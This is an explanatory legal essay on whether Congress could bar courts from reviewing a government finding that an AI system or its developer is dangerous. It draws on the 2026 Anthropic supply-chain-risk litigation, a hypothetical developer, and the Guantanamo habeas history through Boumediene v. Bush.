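# Can Congress bar courts from reviewing a government finding that an AI system or developer is dangerous?

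## The question and the legal terms it uses

Jurisdiction stripping is when the United States Congress takes away the federal courts' power to hear a class of cases. In 2006, Congress barred the courts from hearing cases brought by prisoners at Guantanamo Bay whom the executive had classed as enemy combatants, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that bar unconstitutional in *Boumediene v. Bush*. The question here is whether Congress could likewise bar courts from reviewing a government finding that an AI system or its developer is dangerous.

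The question has been a practical one since early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk to national security. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in September on a parallel label under a different statute. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Both courts considered the company's arguments and ruled on them. A review bar is a statutory clause that forbids courts to hear some or all challenges to an executive decision. Congress would use one to try to end such a lawsuit before any judge considered those arguments.

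### How a designation works

A designation is a formal finding by the executive branch that a person, company or product belongs to a dangerous class, with legal consequences attached. An official who calls a product unsafe in a speech has not designated it, because the speech does not change how the law treats the product.

One example is the statute at issue in the California case, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, which is section 3252 of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces. It lets the Secretary of Defense or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force exclude a supplier to reduce the danger that an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" national security systems, such as computer systems for intelligence work or for commanding troops. The secretary must first consult procurement or other relevant officials.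 The secretary must then state in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must send committees of Congress a summary of the reasons.

The section does not require a hearing, an independent fact-finder or a chance for the supplier to answer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin presumed that Congress left out the usual protections for contractors because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. Congress has also loosened the internal checks. Until December 2024, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior Pentagon officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. Congress replaced that requirement with the duty to consult, although the Pentagon's own regulations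 still call for the assessment.

The evidence is the agency's own file. The secretary may classify the determination, and may withhold its basis after finding that disclosing it would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding it. The section does not specify how much evidence the file must contain. Lin found that a four-page memorandum supplied the government's entire rationale in Anthropic's case. The secretary also needs to find only a risk that an adversary may commit sabotage, not that the supplier has already sabotaged anything. An outsider will usually find such a forecast harder to disprove than a claim about a past event.

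The legal consequence is exclusion from contracts that involve national security systems. Lin noted that section 3252 gives the secretary no power to shut a company out of other agencies or to make every defence contractor stop working with it. The commercial damage can be much larger than the formal exclusion. Anthropic said the government's wider ban on its technology could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

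Much depends on what the government applies the label to, and the enemy combatant label applied to people. *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does legal and policy research for Congress, describes how the Pentagon set up Combatant Status Review Tribunals (CSRTs), military panels that confirmed or rejected each detainee's status. A man whose status was confirmed could be detained for as long as the "war on terror" lasted.

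A designated company cannot be jailed, but it loses business, potentially across everything it sells, because the finding concerns the firm itself and not one of its products. A product designation is narrower for the maker, which can go on selling everything else, but it also affects whoever was using the product. Federal purchasing law already has something close to a product designation. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* requires agency heads to assess the supply chain risk of "covered articles", which include information technology, and provides for orders to exclude or remove those the government judges too risky.

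Labelling an AI system dangerous and labelling its developer dangerous can have nearly the same commercial effect if one flagship model brings in most of the developer's money. But the two labels require different proof. A laboratory can test whether a model can help a novice break into a computer network, while deciding whether a company would betray its customer requires a judgement about people. In the California litigation, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the rest of its case rested on distrust of the company.

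### Where the law on review comes from

*Jurisdiction* is a court's power to decide a given matter. A court without it must dismiss the case, however strong the claim. Article III of the Constitution creates "one supreme Court" and leaves it to Congress whether to establish any others, so the lower federal courts have only the jurisdiction that statutes give them. The Supreme Court hears nearly all its cases on appeal, and the Constitution grants it that appellate jurisdiction "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". The Congressional Research Service's *The Exceptions Clause and Congressional Control over Supreme Court Jurisdiction* (2024) points out that Congress has never opened the federal courts to every case that Article III would allow. For example, federal courts can generally hear a lawsuit on the ground that the parties are citizens of different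 states only if more than $75,000 is at stake.

Congress uses this ordinary power to bar judicial review, sometimes bluntly. One provision on supply chain risk in the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* states that no action the Secretary takes under it "shall be subject to review in any Federal court". Such bars appeal to Congress because they prevent courts from making decisions it would oppose. Epps and Trammell (2023), in *The False Promise of Jurisdiction Stripping*, doubt that the tactic works in practice, regardless of whether the Constitution permits it.

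The law is unsettled on how far the Constitution permits Congress to bar judicial review. The best-known limit comes from *United States v. Klein* (1872), which the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power over Court Decisions* (2024) describes. During the Civil War, the government seized and sold cotton belonging to a man who later received a presidential pardon, and his estate sued for the proceeds. The Supreme Court had just held in another case that a pardon entitled an owner to the money. Congress responded by telling courts to treat a pardon as proof of disloyalty and to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction when they saw one. The Supreme Court refused to follow this instruction, reasoning that Congress could have barred a whole class of appeals but could not use jurisdiction to dictate which side should win.

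*Klein* limits Congress's power to rig a case, but few precedents address a clause that denies everyone judicial review. The Supreme Court has upheld several exceptions to its own appellate jurisdiction, including one that let it review questions of law in admiralty cases but not the facts. According to the Congressional Research Service, none of those exceptions fully prevented the Court from considering a constitutional question it could otherwise have resolved. Some scholars think Congress's power to make exceptions is nearly unlimited, while others think Congress may not take away the Court's role as final judge of important constitutional questions. Even scholars who read the power broadly generally accept that Congress may not use it in a way that violates another part of the Constitution. For a designation, the two parts that matter most are the Suspension Clause and the Due Process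 Clause.

*Habeas corpus* is a court order that requires a jailer to justify a person's detention or release the person. The Latin roughly means a command to bring the prisoner's body to the court, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Habeas Corpus Clause*. The Suspension Clause, in Article I, forbids the government to suspend the writ unless "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it".

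While the writ of habeas corpus is suspended, the executive can hold people indefinitely without review by a judge. The National Constitution Center counts only four suspensions since ratification, the first during the Civil War. Most authorities think that only Congress can order one. Without suspending the writ, Congress may replace habeas with another procedure that performs enough of the same functions, which lawyers call an adequate substitute. The Supreme Court enforced the Suspension Clause in *Boumediene*.

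*Due process* is the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes a person's "life, liberty, or property". At its simplest, it requires the government to tell people what it is about to do to them and why, and to let them respond to someone who has not already made up their mind. A judge asks whether the government has taken something the clause protects and, if so, how much procedure was due, which depends on the stakes, the chance of a mistake and the urgency. In a designation case, the judge may have to decide whether the agency had to give notice and hear a reply before it acted, and whether the Constitution entitles the designated party to review by some court once a review bar takes effect.

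The *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), passed in 1946, is the usual basis for challenging a federal agency's decision in court. The judge asks whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and had reasons that the evidence in its file could support. A decision that meets this test stands even if the judge would have decided differently. If it fails, the court usually sets it aside, and the agency may often try again with a better explanation. Title 41 borrows much of this test for supply chain orders, which the appeals court in Washington must hold unlawful if it finds them "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion".

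Courts presume that agency action is reviewable. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court held that judges should not read a statute as cutting off review without persuasive reason to believe that Congress meant to. But the presumption is only a rule for reading statutes, and the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), by their own terms, do not apply where another statute precludes review. Congress can therefore take away APA review by ordinary legislation if it writes clearly enough, but it cannot override the Suspension Clause or the Due Process Clause that way.

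### An invented case: Developer D

Suppose Congress passes a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The law allows a Secretary to designate any such model "an unacceptable danger", and deploying the model becomes a federal crime as soon as it is designated. The law provides no hearing beforehand and no appeal to another official afterwards. Under one clause, "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" the Secretary's finding. The clause does not mention constitutional claims, habeas corpus, or what a defendant may argue at a criminal trial.

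Developer D is a US company that sells access to a frontier model over the internet. The Secretary designates that model without notice to D, and the letter D receives states the finding but not the evidence. The designation applies to the model, but D must switch it off that day or risk prosecution. D complies and begins to lose customers. The government has not arrested any of D's staff or charged the company. D's engineers believe the Secretary is mistaken about what the model can do, and D wants a judge to look at the evidence.

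## How the Military Commissions Act closed the courts to detainees

Developer D wants a judge to review the evidence behind a designation, as did the men the United States held at Guantanamo Bay. In 2004 the Supreme Court allowed those detainees to bring their cases to federal court, and over the next two years Congress passed two statutes to stop them.

The government began sending prisoners to Guantanamo, a naval base on land the United States leases from Cuba, in early 2002. *Enemy Combatant Detainees* (Elsea and Garcia 2010) describes how the Bush administration decided that none of them qualified as a prisoner of war. It called them all "unlawful enemy combatants" and claimed it could hold them without trial, or keep holding them after a military tribunal acquitted them. The administration had no law barring court review at this point and did not think it needed one, because it believed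 US courts had no jurisdiction over foreigners whom the military held outside sovereign US territory.

### The two rulings of June 2004

The Supreme Court rejected that belief in *Rasul v. Bush*, a case brought by two Australians and twelve Kuwaitis. The government relied on *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), in which the Court had denied habeas review to German prisoners convicted by a US military commission in China. The majority in *Rasul* said *Eisentrager* concerned the constitutional right to habeas corpus, whereas the new petitions relied on a statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2241, which lets federal courts hear habeas petitions "within their respective jurisdictions". It held that the statute covered detainees at the base because the United States had "complete jurisdiction and control" there. The Court added that nothing stopped the detainees from bringing other kinds of lawsuit.

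Because *Rasul* rested on a statute, Congress could undo it by amending the statute. The justices would not decide for another four years whether the Constitution itself guaranteed habeas to a foreigner at Guantanamo.

On the same day, the Court decided the case of a US citizen, *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*. A majority agreed that Congress had allowed the military to detain enemy combatants captured in Afghanistan when it authorised the use of force in 2001. But a citizen who disputed being an enemy combatant had to receive notice of the facts behind the label and a fair chance to rebut them before a neutral decision-maker. Justice O'Connor's lead opinion, which lacked a majority, suggested that this hearing could be modest. The government might use hearsay (second-hand reports of what someone said), and the hearing might start from a presumption that the government's evidence was good.

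### What a CSRT did

The Pentagon acted on the sketch within days. On 7 July 2004 it ordered a Combatant Status Review Tribunal for each of the 594 detainees then at the base, and the Department of Defense (2004) presented the order as its response to "last week's decisions by the Supreme Court". DVIDS's *DoD to Review Status of All Guantanamo Detainees* (2004), a release from the Pentagon's media service, reports that a senior official told reporters "multiple layers of review" had already found every one of them to be an enemy combatant. The panels were therefore checking a conclusion that their own department had reached and was defending in public.

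The order defined an enemy combatant as someone who was "part of or supporting Taliban or al Qaida forces, or associated forces" fighting the United States or its coalition partners. Judge Joyce Hens Green of the federal trial court in Washington asked government lawyers how broadly "supporting" applied. They told her that the military could hold a Swiss woman who gave money to what she believed was an orphans' charity, if the charity was really a front for al-Qaeda. They said it could also hold a person who taught English to the son of an al-Qaeda member.

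The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008), which asked the Supreme Court to hear a later dispute about the tribunals, describes their procedure. Each panel had three commissioned officers who had not taken part in capturing, interrogating or previously classifying the detainee. Another officer, the recorder, searched government files, then chose and presented the evidence. The rules required him to include any evidence that the detainee was not an enemy combatant. The panel then decided whether a preponderance of the evidence (more than half its weight) showed that the detainee was an enemy combatant. A legal adviser and the tribunals' director reviewed each result before it became final.

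The detainee had no lawyer, only a "personal representative", an officer who could not be a military lawyer. Elsea and Garcia note that this officer had to tell the detainee that he was not his advocate and that nothing the detainee said to him would be confidential. The representative could read the classified evidence and comment on it to the panel, but the detainee received only an unclassified summary, so he might never learn who had accused him or exactly what he was accused of. He could testify and call witnesses if they were "reasonably available", but a commander could keep a soldier from attending for operational reasons, and witnesses from outside the government had to attend at their own expense.

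Courtroom rules of evidence did not apply, and the panel could freely admit hearsay. It also had to presume that the government's evidence was "genuine and accurate" unless the detainee rebutted it, which was hard to do if he had not seen it. He could deny a general accusation, but he could hardly show that a particular informant had a grudge if he did not know who the informant was.

The Pentagon considered the procedure generous. Its fact sheet, *Combatant Status Review Tribunals* (2006), pointed out that the Army already used similar hearings to decide who was a prisoner of war, that the Supreme Court had mentioned those hearings with approval in *Hamdi*, and that the tribunals added a personal representative and a search for evidence helpful to the detainee. The comparison is fair to the written rules, but in practice the search was less thorough than they suggested. Elsea and Garcia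 report that the government admitted in litigation that research teams collected the files and passed them to "case writers" with about two weeks' training, so the officer presenting a case may not have seen everything the government had.

Between July 2004 and March 2005 the Pentagon held 558 hearings. The panels confirmed 520 men as enemy combatants and cleared 38. The Department of Defense's *Combatant Status Review Tribunal Summary* carries the count to June 2007 and gives it by year:

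| Year | Hearings | Confirmed | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 532 | 503 | 29 |
| 2005 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| 2006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 572 | 534 | 38 |

About one man in fifteen won. The panels officially found that the 38 were "no longer" enemy combatants, which avoided admitting that the military had been wrong to classify them that way. Five had already gone home when the Navy Secretary announced the results (Rhem, 2005, *38 Guantanamo Detainees to Be Freed After Tribunals*).

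A low clearance rate is weak evidence that the hearings were inadequate, since careful screening beforehand would produce the same number. Later court decisions are stronger evidence. By January 2010, after the Supreme Court had reopened the courts, Elsea and Garcia count nine detainees whom judges found lawfully held and 32 for whom judges found, or the government conceded, that there was no authority to hold them. Those 41 were not a random sample of the men at Guantanamo, and the legal definition had changed slightly by then. Still, nearly every detainee had been through a CSRT, and a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the panels had confirmed many men on evidence that a judge would not accept.

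### The Detainee Treatment Act and *Hamdan*

After *Rasul*, lawyers filed dozens of habeas petitions in Washington, and two judges of the same court disagreed about what the ruling meant. Judge Richard Leon dismissed seven petitions, reasoning that foreigners in the detainees' position had no constitutional rights for a court to enforce. Judge Green held that the detainees had due process rights and that the CSRTs violated those rights, mainly because the detainees could not see the important evidence and had no lawyer to see it for them. The appeals in these cases eventually became *Boumediene*.

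While the appeals were pending, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005. The Act amended section 2241 so that no court could hear a habeas petition from a foreigner held at Guantanamo, and it barred lawsuits over conditions there. Instead, it gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, "exclusive jurisdiction" to review the final decisions of Combatant Status Review Tribunals (CSRTs).

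The Act let that court consider two questions. The first was whether the CSRT's decision was "consistent with the standards and procedures specified by the Secretary of Defense", including the rule that a preponderance of the evidence must support the result. The second was whether those standards were themselves lawful, but only "to the extent the Constitution and laws of the United States are applicable". The government argued that the Constitution gave foreigners at Guantanamo no protection, which left the court little to decide on the second question.

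That left courts to check whether the panel had followed the Pentagon's rules, which already allowed hearsay, secret evidence and a presumption that the government's evidence was accurate. A CSRT could follow them all and still be wrong about the detainee. If Congress wrote the same kind of clause for frontier models, a judge could ask whether the Secretary had followed the department's own testing manual before designating Developer D's model, but would have little room to ask whether the model was actually dangerous.

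The Detainee Treatment Act's first test came in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). Salim Hamdan, whom the government accused of having been Osama bin Laden's driver and bodyguard, challenged the military commission that was to try him for war crimes. (Unlike a CSRT, which only settled a detainee's status, a commission tries him for an offence.) The Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case before the Act passed, and the government argued that the Act had removed the Court's jurisdiction. Using ordinary methods of reading statutes, a majority concluded that Congress had not applied the habeas bar to pending cases, so it did not need to decide whether such a bar would be constitutional. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito dissented, believing that the Act had plainly ended the case.

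The Court then held that the President's military commissions violated both the military justice code and the Geneva Conventions. The ruling invalidated the government's system for war-crimes trials, in a case the government thought Congress had already barred the Court from hearing.

### Section 7 of the 2006 Act

The Military Commissions Act of 2006 re-established the military commissions, this time with Congress's authority. In section 7, Congress responded to the jurisdictional part of *Hamdan* by rewriting the bar in section 2241(e) in two parts.

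Paragraph (e)(1) provided that "[n]o court, justice, or judge shall have jurisdiction to hear or consider" a habeas petition from a foreigner in US custody whom the United States had found to be "properly detained as an enemy combatant" or who was "awaiting such determination".

Paragraph (e)(2) removed jurisdiction over "any other action against the United States or its agents" that related to such a detainee's "detention, transfer, treatment, trial, or conditions of confinement". It covered claims for damages over torture, as well as requests to stop a transfer to another country or to improve medical care, and it applied even after the detainee's release. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down the habeas bar in (e)(1) because the D.C. Circuit's review was too weak a substitute for habeas. Paragraph (e)(2) remained in force, and it more closely resembles anything Congress might write for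 a company.

To prevent a repeat of *Hamdan*, section 7(b) applied the bar to "all cases, without exception, pending on or after" the date of enactment. Detainees later argued that this wording still did not cover pending habeas petitions. According to the Supreme Court's official summary of *Boumediene*, the Court rejected that argument, so even the majority that struck down the bar accepted that Congress had written it clearly enough to cover those petitions. The Act did not claim to suspend habeas. The government argued that the detainees had no constitutional right to the writ, so there was nothing to suspend.

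The 2006 bar also covered many more people than the 2005 one, which applied only to detainees at Guantanamo. It applied to foreigners held by any federal agency anywhere in the world, including lawful permanent residents arrested inside the United States. The government invoked it against Ali al-Marri, a Qatari student living legally in Illinois, whom it had moved from a criminal case into military custody in South Carolina. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina, found that he did not fit the statutory definition, so it could hear his case without ruling on whether the bar was constitutional.

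Section 7 kept one way into court, the D.C. Circuit review that the 2005 Act had created, so the bar was never total at Guantanamo. But that review began from a CSRT decision, and only the Pentagon's detainees at Guantanamo had CSRTs. Anyone held by the CIA, or by the military elsewhere, had no decision to appeal and therefore no access to any court. A man still "awaiting" his determination was in the same position, and the Act set no deadline for making one.

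Even for detainees who qualified for review, lawyers spent years arguing about what the judges could read. In *Bismullah v. Gates* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that it needed all the reasonably available information the government had about a detainee, whether or not the recorder had shown it to the Combatant Status Review Tribunal. It compared reviewing only the evidence the recorder had selected to judging whether a fraction is more than one half by looking only at the numerator. The Department of Justice replied that the court should see only what the tribunal had seen, and intelligence chiefs warned that wider disclosure would endanger national security. In February 2008 the full court split five to five over whether to rehear the case. Judge Randolph, who wanted a rehearing, pointed out that the recorders had not saved the material they left out, so nobody could reconstruct what a particular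 recorder had found.

### The argument in the Senate

The Senate debated the bill over two days in September 2006, a few weeks before the midterm elections. On the first day it defeated a substitute from Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. The substitute was the version the committee had approved by 15 votes to 9. It also barred habeas petitions, but only from foreigners held outside the United States (Congressional Record, *Military Commissions Act of 2006*, 2006).

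On 28 September senators considered an amendment that would have deleted the habeas provision. Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, sponsored it with the Democrat Patrick Leahy.

Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had helped negotiate the bill, made the main case for the bar. He argued that identifying the enemy is a military job for which judges have no training, and that prisoners in earlier wars had not gone to federal court to contest their status. He quoted the warning in *Eisentrager* that such cases would "hamper the war effort" and pull commanders away from the fighting to defend themselves in court. John Cornyn of Texas added that Congress had not taken away the detainees' rights, because a CSRT followed by review in the D.C. Circuit was an adequate substitute. The administration also complained that about 200 pending petitions were clogging the courts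 and that most were frivolous, according to Senator Gordon Smith, who disputed this.

Graham put eight examples of these filings into the record. One group of Kuwaitis wanted dictionaries, along with high-speed internet for their lawyers. Another detainee wanted to watch DVDs said to be family videos, and others complained about mail, medical treatment or interrogation. The litigation had spread well beyond the question of who was an enemy combatant, but none of the eight filings, as Graham described them, sought a ruling on that question. They were good evidence for limiting lawsuits about conditions, as (e)(2) did, but had little bearing on whether a detainee should be able to show that the military had the wrong person.

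Jon Kyl of Arizona argued from history. The United States held more than 425,000 enemy prisoners on its own soil during the Second World War, and he knew of only one who had filed a habeas petition, an American of Italian descent. If they had all had that right, he said, the country could not have fought the war. Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, thought this kind of reasoning was circular. Saying that terrorists should not have habeas assumes that the detainee is a terrorist, and habeas exists so that a detainee can dispute that. Feingold's point seems stronger here, because a soldier captured in uniform rarely disputes which army he belongs to, while many of the men at Guantanamo denied having joined any.

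Specter and Kyl also disagreed about precedent, and both claimed too much. Kyl read *Hamdi* as protecting only citizens. Specter pointed to a line in O'Connor's opinion about "every individual" detained within the United States, and to *Rasul*, which had involved foreigners. But *Hamdi* concerned a citizen and *Rasul* was decided under a statute, so neither case settled what the Constitution guaranteed a foreigner at Guantanamo. Specter had a stronger argument about the D.C. Circuit's review. "The Secretary of Defense should not decide what the constitutional standards are," he told the Senate. The Pentagon wrote the standards, and the court could do little more than check that the Pentagon had met them.

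Leahy compared the bill with the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks. That law let the Attorney General hold a foreigner suspected of terrorism for seven days, after which the government had to charge him, begin deporting him or let him go. He could seek habeas throughout. Five years later, with no new attack on US soil, Leahy saw no reason for a harsher rule. He asked his colleagues to imagine a permanent resident who gives money to a Muslim charity that the government suspects of passing funds to terrorists, and who then disappears into detention with no way to challenge it in court.

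The habeas amendment failed 48–51. The Senate then passed the bill 65–34, according to JURIST's *Senate passes military commissions bill after rejecting habeas amendment* (2006). Specter voted for the bill although he had called its habeas provision a return to the days before Magna Carta. Smith, an Oregon Republican who had supported the amendment, also intended to vote for the bill and said he would leave its constitutionality to the judges. Levin had predicted the courts would strike the provision down.

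The D.C. Circuit upheld the bar in February 2007, holding that foreigners outside sovereign US territory had no constitutional right to habeas. That September, supporters of habeas tried again in the Senate, which Democrats now controlled. Melber (2007) reports that they won 56 votes, four short of the 60 they needed to attach a repeal of the bar to a defence spending bill. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the detainees' appeal.

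## Why the Supreme Court struck down the bar in Boumediene

The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Supreme Court first refused to hear the detainees' case, *Boumediene*, then agreed to hear it in June 2007. The Court ruled for them on 12 June 2008 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, and Justices Stevens, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer joined it.

US forces had seized some of the men on the battlefield in Afghanistan and taken custody of others as far away as Bosnia and Gambia. A CSRT had found each of them to be an enemy combatant, though all denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The Court left the trial court in Washington to decide whether their denials were true and whether the President had authority to hold them at all.

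The Court read section 7 as covering petitions already pending, so the detainees could not win on the statute's wording. They had to show that the Suspension Clause protected foreigners at Guantanamo, that Congress had not lawfully suspended the writ, and that review in the D.C. Circuit was too weak to replace it.

### A clear bar, and a Constitution that still applied

Under the clear-statement rule, courts read a statute as barring constitutional claims only if its text does so unmistakably. In holding that section 7 passed this test, Kennedy described the rule as a kind of dialogue between judges and legislators. The Court can signal that it prefers a reading that avoids constitutional trouble, and Congress can then amend the statute or leave it alone. If Congress amends it, judges must respect the new text and decide the constitutional question. Congress had passed section 7 as a direct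 reply to *Hamdan*, so the Court could not honestly read it narrowly. The clear drafting settled the statute's meaning in the government's favor, but it also meant the Court had to decide the constitutional issue.

The government argued that the Suspension Clause gave foreigners no rights outside US sovereign territory. Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" over Guantanamo under a 1903 lease.

Both sides looked for support in English practice before 1789, and Kennedy thought neither found enough. English judges had heard habeas petitions from foreigners, including enemy foreigners held in England. But nobody could produce a case about a prisoner whom the government called an enemy and held abroad, in a place it fully controlled. The writ's reach also followed no neat pattern. In 1759 English courts could send it to Ireland, a separate kingdom, but not to Scotland, which had merged with England.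 Kennedy suspected a practical reason, since English law generally applied in Ireland but not in Scotland. Each side argued that the lack of precedent helped its case, but he declined to infer much from it, partly because most reports of eighteenth-century habeas proceedings were never printed.

Kennedy relied more on the Court's own decisions about the Constitution overseas. After the war with Spain in 1898, the justices applied only some constitutional rights in the new territories, depending on what was workable. They considered practical conditions again in the 1950s, in cases about military trials of American civilians on bases in England and Japan. Kennedy read *Eisentrager*, the 1950 case about German prisoners, the same way. In his view, the prisoners lost partly because a hearing would have required shipping space and guards.

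Kennedy also thought a rule based on formal sovereignty was dangerous. The United States had controlled Guantanamo since 1898. If the government was right, it could give up formal title to a piece of land, lease it back with total control, and then govern there without any legal limit. Kennedy refused to give the President and Congress "the power to switch the Constitution on or off at will".

Instead, he set out three factors for deciding how far the Suspension Clause reaches:

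- **The prisoner's citizenship and status, and the quality of the process that decided that status.** The detainees were not citizens, but they denied being enemies, whereas the Germans in *Eisentrager* had apparently not disputed it. The Germans had also had a real trial, with detailed charges, lawyers and the right to cross-examine witnesses. The CSRTs fell well short of that. This factor favoured the detainees.
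- **The places of capture and detention.** Both lay outside sovereign US territory, which counted against the detainees. But the United States had shared authority over the German prison with its allies and did not plan to stay, while its control of Guantanamo was complete and had no end date. Kennedy concluded that "in every practical sense Guantanamo is not abroad".
- **The practical obstacles to a hearing.** Habeas cases would cost money and distract soldiers. Still, the government offered no credible argument that they would harm the mission at a fortified base of 45 square miles. In 1950 the army had been helping to run an occupation zone of 18 million people.

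The Court had never before held that foreigners detained where another country was formally sovereign had any constitutional rights. Kennedy acknowledged this but wrote that no earlier case had combined such long executive detention with such complete US control of the territory. He also said the government would have had a stronger case if the prison had been in an active war zone. Courts use these factors to decide whether the Suspension Clause applies overseas, so a company based in California would not need to rely on them.

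### Why the substitute failed

No one claimed that the 2006 Act formally suspended habeas, so the government's only remaining defence was that D.C. Circuit review under the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 was an adequate substitute for habeas.

The Court had accepted replacements for habeas before. In *United States v. Hayman* (1952) and *Swain v. Pressley* (1977), it upheld laws that sent convicted prisoners to the court that had sentenced them, or to the local courts of Washington, D.C., instead of to an ordinary habeas court. Those laws changed where the hearing took place without narrowing it. Both also had a saving clause, which let a prisoner go back to habeas if the new procedure proved inadequate. The 2005 and 2006 Acts had no such clause, and their sponsors had said plainly that they wanted less review. Senator Jon Kyl told the Senate in December 2005 that the new procedure was "not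 habeas-corpus review". This counted against the law, because the government had to persuade the Court that the procedure was nearly as good as habeas.

Kennedy declined to list everything an adequate substitute for habeas must contain, but he treated two requirements as beyond dispute. The prisoner must have a meaningful opportunity to show that the government is holding him because it misapplied or misread the law, and the court must be able to order his release.

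The weaker a prisoner's earlier hearing, the more a habeas court has to do. A convicted prisoner has had a trial before a judge with no stake in the result, so a habeas court can generally accept the facts found there. Someone whom the executive detains on its own order has had no such trial. Kennedy compared this to the Court's due process cases, in which the Court considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help.

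The CSRT was a weak first hearing, in which a detainee without a lawyer had to answer allegations he might not have seen. Kennedy thought there was "considerable risk of error" even if everyone acted diligently and in good faith. A mistake could also keep a man detained for a generation, since nobody knew when the war would end.

The Court's review was narrower in two Second World War cases, *Ex parte Quirin* and *In re Yamashita*. The enemy prisoners had been through military trials, and the Court asked only whether the military had legal authority to try them. General Yamashita had six military lawyers. Kennedy did not endorse those trials, which later justices had criticised, but he noted that they had an adversarial structure that CSRTs lacked.

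A court reviewing a CSRT therefore had to be able to correct its errors, weigh the government's evidence, admit new evidence in the detainee's favour and order release. The majority compared each of these powers, together with the power to hear a challenge to the President's legal authority, with the 2005 Act:

| Power | What the 2005 Act provided | The majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order release | Nothing explicit | Assumed that judges could read this power into the Act |
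| Hear a challenge to the President's authority to detain | Review of whether the Pentagon's standards were lawful | Assumed that the Act might allow it |
| Correct factual errors and weigh the evidence | Review of whether the panel followed Pentagon standards, including the presumption in favour of government evidence | Assumed for argument's sake that the Act allowed it |
| Admit new evidence that helps the detainee | On its face, nothing from outside the CSRT's record | Found no wording that could allow evidence discovered after the hearing |

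Kennedy resolved nearly every doubt in the government's favour. He even assumed that the D.C. Circuit's first *Bismullah* ruling was correct, which let judges see information favourable to the detainee that the government could reasonably have gathered at the time. A detainee still could not present evidence that came to light later.

This had already happened to one of the men before the Court. Mohamed Nechla had asked his CSRT to contact his employer, who he said would confirm that he had no connection with al-Qaeda. The panel agreed the testimony was relevant but decided the employer was not reasonably available. By 2008 Nechla's lawyers said the employer was ready to testify, but the 2005 Act gave the D.C. Circuit no way to hear him.

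The government pointed out that a detainee with new evidence could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for another CSRT. Under the Pentagon's own instruction, that decision was a matter of "unreviewable discretion". In Kennedy's view, this was not a substitute for a judge, because the detainee needed permission from the department holding him.

Kennedy warned against concluding that Congress could have saved the Act by adding one sentence about new evidence. Even if the Court could stretch the text to supply every missing power, he wrote, the result would come close to restoring the habeas process that Congress had tried to remove, and the Act's language did not allow that reading. The Act's ban on new evidence is the firmest ground for the holding. The other gaps are harder to turn into a rule, because Kennedy never said which of them would have been fatal on its own.

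The Court also made some allowances for the government. The military could have a reasonable time to screen new prisoners, and judges should normally wait until a CSRT had ruled. The government could ask to have all the cases heard in one trial court, which should protect intelligence sources as far as it could. The Court excused the detainees from going through the D.C. Circuit first only because some had already waited six years. It did not decide whether the CSRTs violated due process, holding that habeas would be needed even if they did not.

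### The dissents

Chief Justice Roberts thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional question. His dissent, which Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito joined, called the 2005 system "the most generous set of procedural protections ever afforded" to foreigners held as enemy combatants. No detainee had yet completed a review in the D.C. Circuit, so nobody knew how well the system worked. Roberts also quoted Kennedy and Stevens, both now in the majority, who had written when the Court first refused the case in 2007 that the detainees should ordinarily use the procedures Congress had given them before asking for a constitutional ruling.

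Much of the disagreement between Roberts and Kennedy was about what a CSRT was. Roberts thought the military had already classified each man through several layers of review, and that the CSRT let him challenge the result much as a habeas hearing would. On that view, a detainee got two rounds of review, one before officers and one before federal judges. Kennedy said the total protection a detainee received mattered, not the label. But the label affects how generous that protection looks. A CSRT counted as review was an extra safeguard that earlier prisoners of war had not had, but if it was the original decision, it was a hearing without a lawyer, and a court then had to be able to fix its mistakes.

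Roberts also relied on *Hamdi*, where the lead opinion had suggested that a military tribunal could give even a US citizen the modest hearing he was owed. Congress had built its system around that suggestion, and Roberts accused the majority of a "constitutional bait and switch". Kennedy replied that the passage had not commanded a majority, and that *Hamdi* was a due process case in which ordinary habeas remained available throughout. He was right as a matter of precedent, but the administration understandably felt misled, since the *Hamdi* opinion was the best guidance it had in 2004.

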